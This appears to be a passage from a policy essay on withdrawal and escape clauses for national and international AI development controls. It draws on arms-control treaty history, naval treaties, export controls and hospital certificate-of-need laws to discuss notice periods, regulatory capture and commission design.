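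Only North Korea has used the NPT's withdrawal clause, which requires three months' notice. It gave notice in March 1993 and suspended its withdrawal that June, with one day left. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave after the one remaining day, blaming hostile American policy and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Many states, including the United States, still don't recognise the withdrawal, but North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. An AI agreement should require a state that halts its withdrawal to give the full notice again if it later decides to leave.

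The ABM case is closer to the AI problem. The United States gave notice in December 2001 and left the treaty six months later without accusing Russia of anything. President George W. Bush said the treaty kept the country from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue states", none of which had signed it. Russia abandoned another arms treaty, START II, the day after the withdrawal took effect. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer. So a state can lawfully leave a treaty because of a third party and still provoke its treaty partner.

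No party invoked START's withdrawal clause before the treaty expired. Its successor, New START, also let states withdraw, but in 2023 Russia alleged American violations and "suspended" its participation instead, a step the treaty doesn't provide for. A state that wants the benefits of leaving without formally withdrawing might not use an escape clause at all.

The best recent example of states leaving a treaty because a rival never joined is the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which Russia did not sign. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal. A state at war when its notice runs out stays bound until the war ends, so Ukraine could not use the withdrawal clause to leave during its war with Russia. A similar bar on withdrawing from an AI agreement during a crisis would give states a reason to leave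 before one began.

General treaty law gives a state little basis for leaving a treaty that has no exit clause. Finke suggests that a state might rely on a fundamental change of circumstances, such as an outsider gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. But under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the change must be one the parties did not foresee, and anyone negotiating an AI agreement will foresee this one. That is a good reason to include an exit clause.

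### The battleship escalator

The second London Naval Treaty, which the United States, Britain and France signed in March 1936, limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns. Japan had walked out of the talks, so the treaty let its members respond to a rival outside it without withdrawing. If Japan had not accepted the gun limit by April 1937, the limit would rise to 16 inches for everyone. If an outsider built a ship over the limits, a separate "escalator" clause let any member exceed them as far as it thought its security required. The member first had to notify the others, give its reasons and consult them about keeping the increase small.

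Japan refused the gun limit, so the limit rose. In February 1938 the three governments asked Japan whether it was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons, and Japan declined to say. They invoked the escalator clause and on 30 June agreed on a new limit of 45,000 tons.

Japan had begun building the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937. It displaced about 64,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns, and foreign navies learned the true figures only years later. The new limit therefore came almost eight months after work on the ship began and was still about 19,000 tons below its displacement. But the members raised one limit by a fixed amount and kept the rest of the treaty until war broke out in 1939, whereas full exit would have removed every limit at once.

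Britain benefited less from the higher gun limit than the United States did. It wanted its new battleships ready by 1940, so it ordered 14-inch guns in 1936 and couldn't change them without a long delay. American ships at an earlier stage got 16-inch guns. The right to exceed a limit does little for a country that needs a year or two to use it, so the calculation should include the restart time $R$.

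### Why Finke recommends four months' notice

Finke bases a notice period on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips to train a model at the agreement's limit and starts building a data centre for them. Members need to be free of the limit before the building is finished. The fastest plans for the largest data centres, which use about a gigawatt of power, allow 12 months for construction, but the quickest construction of any leading facility so far took about four. Finke therefore recommends four months' notice. This is shorter than in most treaties, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that two political scientists studied.

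The scenario assumes that members spot the site on the day work begins. If they take two months to find it and agree on what it is, the data centre will be ready two months before they are allowed to respond. The rival would still have to train a model there, so the delay may be tolerable. But a rival that rents existing data centres or steals a finished model doesn't have to build anything. Finke also warns that construction may get faster.

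A short notice period lets a member leave quickly, but it also gives less protection to the members who stay. If China joined an agreement and then gave notice, the United States would have only four months to react to a competitor that had perhaps prepared in secret for a year. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was much harder to leave. No state could withdraw for about 14 years, withdrawal required two years' notice, and one state's notice ended the treaty for everyone. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and all the limits ended two years later. Finke thinks the treaty succeeded well enough that an AI agreement would not need a withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

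### Reassurance or pretext

The argument for escape clauses is that few governments would accept a control without one. Finke expects governments' views on AI to change faster than their views on most subjects. Similarly, a legislator who worries about China might vote for the 90-day law if it would loosen when the American lead got too small. The clause also gives the rival a reason for restraint, because it won't take effect if the rival keeps to similar limits. States seldom use such clauses. About 190 states belong to the NPT, and one has withdrawn in more than 50 years. No state has left the Biological Weapons Convention.

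But most of those states never wanted nuclear or biological weapons, whereas many companies and governments want faster AI. A rival's progress is also not an extraordinary event. A new Chinese model comes out every few weeks, so anyone who wants the control lifted can point to the latest one. If two states had the same clause, each could treat the other's loosening as grounds for its own, and a false alarm in one might end the controls in both.

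People also disagree about whether the race matters as much as the clause assumes. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger more asserted than demonstrated. A lead could cover one capability or many, be small or large, and last a month or permanently. A slightly better model may matter less than factories, energy supplies or allies.

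The critics are right to object to a clause as vague as the Cold War formula, which makes each state the only judge of its own excuse. But omitting the clause wouldn't solve the problem, at least in a national law, because Congress can repeal the 90-day law whenever it gets nervous about China. A hurried repeal would probably remove all the controls at once.

### A clause for the 90-day law

A drafter has to answer Bauschard's questions first. The clause could measure the lead as the estimated number of months until the rival's models are as good at AI research as the best American ones. Cybersecurity or general benchmark scores would be poor substitutes, because those two estimates are so far apart. Under a halt with the figures used above, officials would start loosening controls when they thought China was six months ($R + M$) from catching up. Under the 90-day law, where a restart takes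 weeks, three months might be enough.

Estimates of a rival's progress can be far too low or far too high. Foreign navies underrated the battleship *Yamato*. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and early in 1960 US intelligence agencies forecast well over 100 Soviet launchers by the middle of 1961. In September 1961, after seeing satellite photographs, they put the number at 10 to 25. An escape clause based on the earlier forecast would have taken effect even though most of those missiles didn't exist.

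Who certifies the estimate matters for the same reason. Intelligence agencies know most about secret Chinese projects, but they answer to a president who may want the law repealed. American companies can see who is distilling their models, but they would profit from looser rules. The law could have intelligence agencies estimate the rival's computing power and unreleased models, and have outside evaluators give its released models the same research tests as American ones. The regulator would then issue the finding, publish a summary and send the full version to the committees of Congress that handle secret material. The regulator should also have to report how much of the rival's progress came from copying. A distilled model can do well on tests even if its makers couldn't have built it alone, and they might be much slower to build the next one.

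When the lead over a rival state falls below the threshold, relaxing the controls proportionately is usually better than lifting them entirely. Officials could cut the wait from 90 days to 60, which would speed up research much less than ending the law. The change would lapse after six months unless the regulator certified again that the lead was below the threshold. If the rival adopted limits of its own, the wait would return to 90 days. The AI Futures Project's risk ceiling would move with China's behaviour in the same way. Monitoring and outside evaluators should stay in place throughout, because a company needs them more when it is hurrying.

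Several small matching steps can together end the controls without a vote. The law could allow two steps and require a vote in Congress for any more. If the finding was that the rival's progress came mainly from theft, the regulator would keep the waiting period unchanged and order companies to improve their security.

### Export controls and a deal with China

Export controls keep $C$ long. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* credits the democracies' lead in computing power partly to American limits on chip sales, and argues that the main task now is to avoid squandering it. If China could double its computing power by buying chips freely, its research would be about 1.4 times as fast by the square-root rule. It would then catch up with a halted United States in roughly eight and a half months instead of 12, and the halt could last only two and a half months instead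 of six.

Amodei wants to coordinate with China on AI safety without retreating on export controls. These aims are consistent, but they ask a lot of China, which would have to accept limits on its AI research while the United States withheld its best chips. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will never agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. The paper therefore recommends that the United States be ready to threaten to throttle China, presumably by restricting its access to computing power, and to give up the threat in return for limits on both sides.

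Export controls give the United States something to trade for a deal, but they also protect it if the deal fails. If it lifted them to get a deal that then failed, it would face a rival with far more computing power and have much less time to respond. It could reduce this risk by easing the controls gradually, for example by selling chips only for data centres that inspectors can monitor, and by stopping if inspectors find violations.

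Amodei is stricter about a full pause than about slowing down. In November he called pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. On 7 December, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China. In practice, that condition lets Beijing decide whether a pause happens and would let either government end one by refusing inspections.

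A joint agreement could last far longer than American limits alone, and the AI Futures Project thinks it could gain years or even decades. But the overhang would grow all that time, so the group also proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". Finke describes proposals under which members would hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure and could withhold them to shut it down. Both ideas would deter states from leaving, which an escape clause is meant to make easy. A state that could lose its data centres by leaving would rarely invoke such a clause, but it would also be much harder to persuade to sign the agreement.

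A first agreement could be much more modest. Each government could keep its own controls and escape clause, and promise only to tell the other before using the clause and to explain the evidence, as the naval powers did in 1938. The governments might then discover a false alarm before both had loosened their controls. Amodei has welcomed the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and the two governments could use the same line for these warnings.

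## Companies and officials who gain from keeping controls

Escape clauses depend on companies being eager to leave a control, and many will be. But a control that lasts for years also gives some people reasons to keep it. Companies that have paid to comply don't want newcomers to avoid the cost, and inspectors and outside evaluators earn their living from the control. These people know most about whether the danger has passed, and they would lose an advantage or income if officials decided that it had.

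Suppose evaluators, risk assessments and secure computing cost every developer $50 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*), so it would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on them. A start-up with revenue of $100 million a year would spend half of its revenue.

A control can also preserve the ranking of companies. Imagine a leader that is three months ahead of a follower and has ten times its computing power. By Gan's square-root rule, the leader's research is about 3.2 times as fast when both have equally good models. The form of the control decides how much of this advantage survives:

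| Control | What happens to the leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| 90-day wait for both | Its research models stay three months ahead |
| 90-day wait for the leader only | The follower can do research with equally good models |
| Cap at the same share of each company's computing power | Its research stays 3.2 times as fast |
| Same fixed cap on computing power for both | The follower does research equally fast |
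| Freeze on training for both | It keeps the better model until the freeze ends |

Each of these controls would slow the leading company, so it might oppose them all at first. But once an equal waiting period or a freeze is in force, ending it would give the follower a chance to overtake, so the leader may then want to keep it.

### Stigler's theory and Yandle's bootleggers

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) applies the argument to technology. A few large companies each gain a lot from a favourable rule, while each voter loses too little to fight it, so the companies do most of the lobbying. Stigler thought that control over who may enter a market was one of the main things industries want. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines from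 1938, had not let in any new major carriers by the time he wrote.

Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, although most of them objected. The chairman of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated them, supported the change. The law ended the Board's power over routes in 1981 and over fares a year later, and closed the Board itself at the start of 1985. An AI law could likewise set a closing date for any agency it creates to run a temporary control.

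Another economist, Bruce Yandle, explained in 1983 how people who profit from a rule can hide behind those who support it on principle. Baptists backed laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers gained because the laws closed their legal competitors for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a reason they could state in public, and the two groups never had to cooperate.

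People who support an AI control because they fear a catastrophe should accept lifting it once safeguards work. But a company that values the control because it holds back its rivals would still oppose lifting it, and could keep arguing that the control is needed for safety.

### Hospital certificates

Certificate-of-need laws are a good test of the theory because they outlasted the federal policy that spread them. These laws require American health care providers to get a state agency's approval before opening or expanding certain facilities or buying certain equipment. Hospital costs were rising fast when a federal law of 1975 threatened to withhold money from states without such a programme, and within four years all but three states had one. Congress repealed the requirement in 1986. *What are the Impacts of Certificate-of-Need Laws?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) reports that 11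 states had ended their programmes by 1990, though some later restored them. In January 2024, 35 states and the District of Columbia still had one.

The original reason for certificate-of-need laws has weakened. States worried that hospitals would build too much and pass on the cost, but Medicare and private insurers have since changed how they pay, so overbuilding is less profitable. Supporters now say that the laws keep struggling hospitals in business, which may be a good reason but isn't why Congress promoted them.

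Courtemanche and Garuccio, who had a grant from the Kentucky Hospital Association, reviewed the research. Most of it indicates that the laws reduce the number of competing facilities, as Stigler would predict. They found little evidence that the laws raise prices or hospitals' profits, possibly because the laws also stop existing hospitals from expanding, or because prices and profits are hard to measure. Studies mostly found that the laws had no effect on quality, or harmed it, for procedures that only hospitals perform. Results were better for outpatient surgery and hospice care.

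Hospitals still value the laws as a way to obstruct competitors. In 32 of the 38 states the review covers, providers can intervene in a competitor's application. In Connecticut, three people can force a public hearing by asking for one in writing. The Center for Studying Health System Change interviewed providers and officials in six states and found that one hospital opposed the laws in one part of a state and supported them in another. Officials said most challenges came from providers contesting a competitor's approval.

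Member hospitals of one state association disagreed about the laws at first, but united behind them once they saw that the laws could block doctor-owned clinics. Support for a control can therefore grow after it takes effect. A legislature that checks who favours an AI control when it passes may miss its later defenders.

Officials were less attached to the laws than the theory might suggest. One state agency had lost about a third of its staff, and several states were simplifying their rules to get fewer applications.

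Campaign contributions also seem to influence the decisions. In *The Effect of Interest Group Pressure on Favorable Regulatory Decisions*, Stratmann and Monaghan studied Georgia, Michigan and Virginia, where governors and state senates help choose the people who decide. Virginia providers that had contributed to campaigns were 32 percentage points more likely to win approval, according to the Mercatus Center, the free-market research centre that published the study. The comparison accounts for region, year and type of application, but contributors may also be larger and better at preparing applications.

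Presidents have had little success in ending the laws. Hamilton's *Yet Another Presidential Administration Calls for Certificate of Need Repeal* (2025), published by a group that campaigns against the laws, reports that every administration since 1987 has called for repeal. Federal pressure has recently had more effect. HFMA's *States overhaul certificate-of-need laws* (2026) reports that nearly half of the 35 states with such laws have told the federal government they plan to loosen or end them. In 2030 Tennessee will replace certificates for most acute care hospitals with a licence that requires them to provide charity care and treat patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The licence serves the newer purpose directly, without giving existing hospitals a way to keep others out.

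### The dispute over Anthropic's proposals

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that only it can easily follow. In *Anthropic Armageddon*, a *Washington Examiner* opinion piece, Miller similarly warned against letting a chief executive build a protective moat around his business. According to Kahn, Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has backed exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets.

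The November plan would cover only companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026) in the investment newsletter *AI*. A small start-up would therefore not have to wait. The plan would affect a company about to catch up, but such a company would already be spending so much on chips that $50 million for compliance would hardly stop it.

The more serious charge is that the plan would preserve Anthropic's rank. In September Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A leading company would want this whether it sincerely feared a race or only wanted to stay ahead.

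*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to companies designing their own regulation. Karpf argues that all of the September proposals benefit Anthropic, which was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the company would revise them if they got in its way. For example, a law requiring embedded evaluators would make rivals do something Anthropic had already decided to do.

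The usual defence, that a leader has the most to lose from a limit, depends on what the law means by a frontier model. The wording quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) covers a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" but doesn't specify the baseline. If the baseline is the best model in the industry, a follower that only catches up doesn't have to wait, and a 90-day wait could cancel a three-month lead. If it is the company's own last model, everyone waits and the ranking stays the same.

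There seems to be no published estimate of how a wait of 60 to 90 days would affect large and small developers separately. Lifland forecasts that such a wait would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months, and Gould and Bostock's figures are also for the overall delay. A legislature would need an estimate for each company, including those just behind the frontier.

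Some of Anthropic's positions don't fit the charge of regulatory capture. A company seeking protection would normally want one lenient federal law that overrides stricter state laws, and immunity from lawsuits if it complies. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei opposes both. By contrast, OpenAI's own framework describes the override of state law in far more detail than the thresholds or assessors, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models and is moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities to safety and security.

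Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its waiting period, according to The Straits Times. This doesn't settle whether the company gains from controls, because it had been public for less than two weeks and its share price had already been moving a lot.

Companies tend to favour whatever limit hurts them least. Leicht (2026) notes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested moving computing power from research to serving customers, and that cynics might say Meta is better at deploying products than at making breakthroughs. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power. In a follow-up article, Parekh points out that caps would directly reduce demand for chips, so Nvidia has more to fear from them. A legislature could ask each company which control it would choose if it were in second place.

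### The pressure to lift too early

In 2026 the people who want no controls, or short ones, have been more powerful than anyone who might gain from long ones. *Trump calls Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang during summit* (Compton, 2026) reports that in September President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" on a call with Nvidia's chief executive. Investors want companies to release models quickly. Willison (2026) quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who explains that a developer recovers much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors match it, so every week of delay is expensive. A mandatory wait on research delays a company's next model, though it does not itself stop the company from selling an existing one.

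Stigler's reasoning also applies to ending the 90-day law early. A few companies and their shareholders would gain a great deal, while everyone else would share the added risk. The public would probably lobby less than the companies, even if it had more to lose in total.

Companies can also get around a control that stays in place. South Carolina reviewed medical projects that cost $600,000 or more, and providers built many imaging centres for just under that amount. Under an AI law, a company could improve its models in steps too small to count as significant. Lifland's forecast generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement, so the real delay could be shorter. If the wait applied only to models at least three points better than the previous one on Epoch AI's index, a company that advanced two points at a time would never have to wait. To prevent this, officials could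 compare each model with the last one that had gone through a full wait.

### Remedies and their costs

The quoted plan would let an agency lengthen the waiting period substantially but doesn't mention shortening it. The body that recommends lifting the control can be separate from the agency that enforces it. Michigan, for example, has a commission set the standards for hospital certificates and a state department decide individual applications. It was the only one of the six states in the interview study where interviewees did not describe the decisions as highly subjective. But hospitals have representatives on the commission, and two hospitals that the state had turned down persuaded the legislature to let them build anyway.

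The process for closing American military bases is a stronger model. For a decade after 1977, local opposition stopped the government from closing any major base. Congress then turned to independent commissions. Under the procedure it adopted in 1990, the president had to accept or reject a commission's whole list. If he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution rejecting all of them. The government closed more than 100 major bases in five rounds. An AI commission's proposals could take effect in the same way, but the commission should be able to propose tightening controls as well as loosening them. If it could only propose loosening, companies would have a strong reason to influence its appointments, and nobody would have an equal reason to resist them.

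Uniform rules make it harder to favour one company. If the wait falls from 90 days to 60 for everyone who meets the same published test, rivals have no individual decision to contest. A company with a dangerous record still needs separate treatment, and a competitor may know something useful about it. The law could let competitors submit evidence without letting them delay a rival by forcing a hearing or appeal.

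Publishing evidence helps outsiders see who benefits from controls. After 60 years, researchers still haven't settled what effects hospital certificate laws have, partly because the laws vary so much between states. An AI regulator could record from the first day what each company spends on compliance, how long it waits for decisions, and how far it trails the leader. Some of these figures are commercially sensitive, but the regulator could publish them by company size.

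Michigan's commission reviews its standards every three years, which would be much too slow for AI. A review date works better if the law also states the control's purpose. If supporters of the 90-day law later defended it as a way to protect jobs, for example, they would have to win a new vote on that purpose. With only an ordinary expiry date, a control can be renewed many times while its justification changes.

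Conflict-of-interest rules matter most for the people who judge the evidence. Illinois suspended its hospital certificate board for several months in 2004 after board members' conflicts of interest came to light. An AI law could bar members of the exit commission from owning shares in developers, chip makers or evaluation firms, and from working for one until a year after they leave the commission.

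Evaluators are harder to separate from the industry. Karpf says Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and predicts that evaluators who earn much less will eventually apply to the companies they assess. A levy equal to 0.1% of Anthropic's August revenue rate would raise $65 million a year, enough to pay about 160 people $400,000 each. The government should collect the money and choose the evaluators, so that no company could punish an unwelcome finding by ending a contract. It should also guarantee their pay for a year or two after a control ends, because evaluators who expect to lose their jobs when it ends have a reason to keep finding risks.
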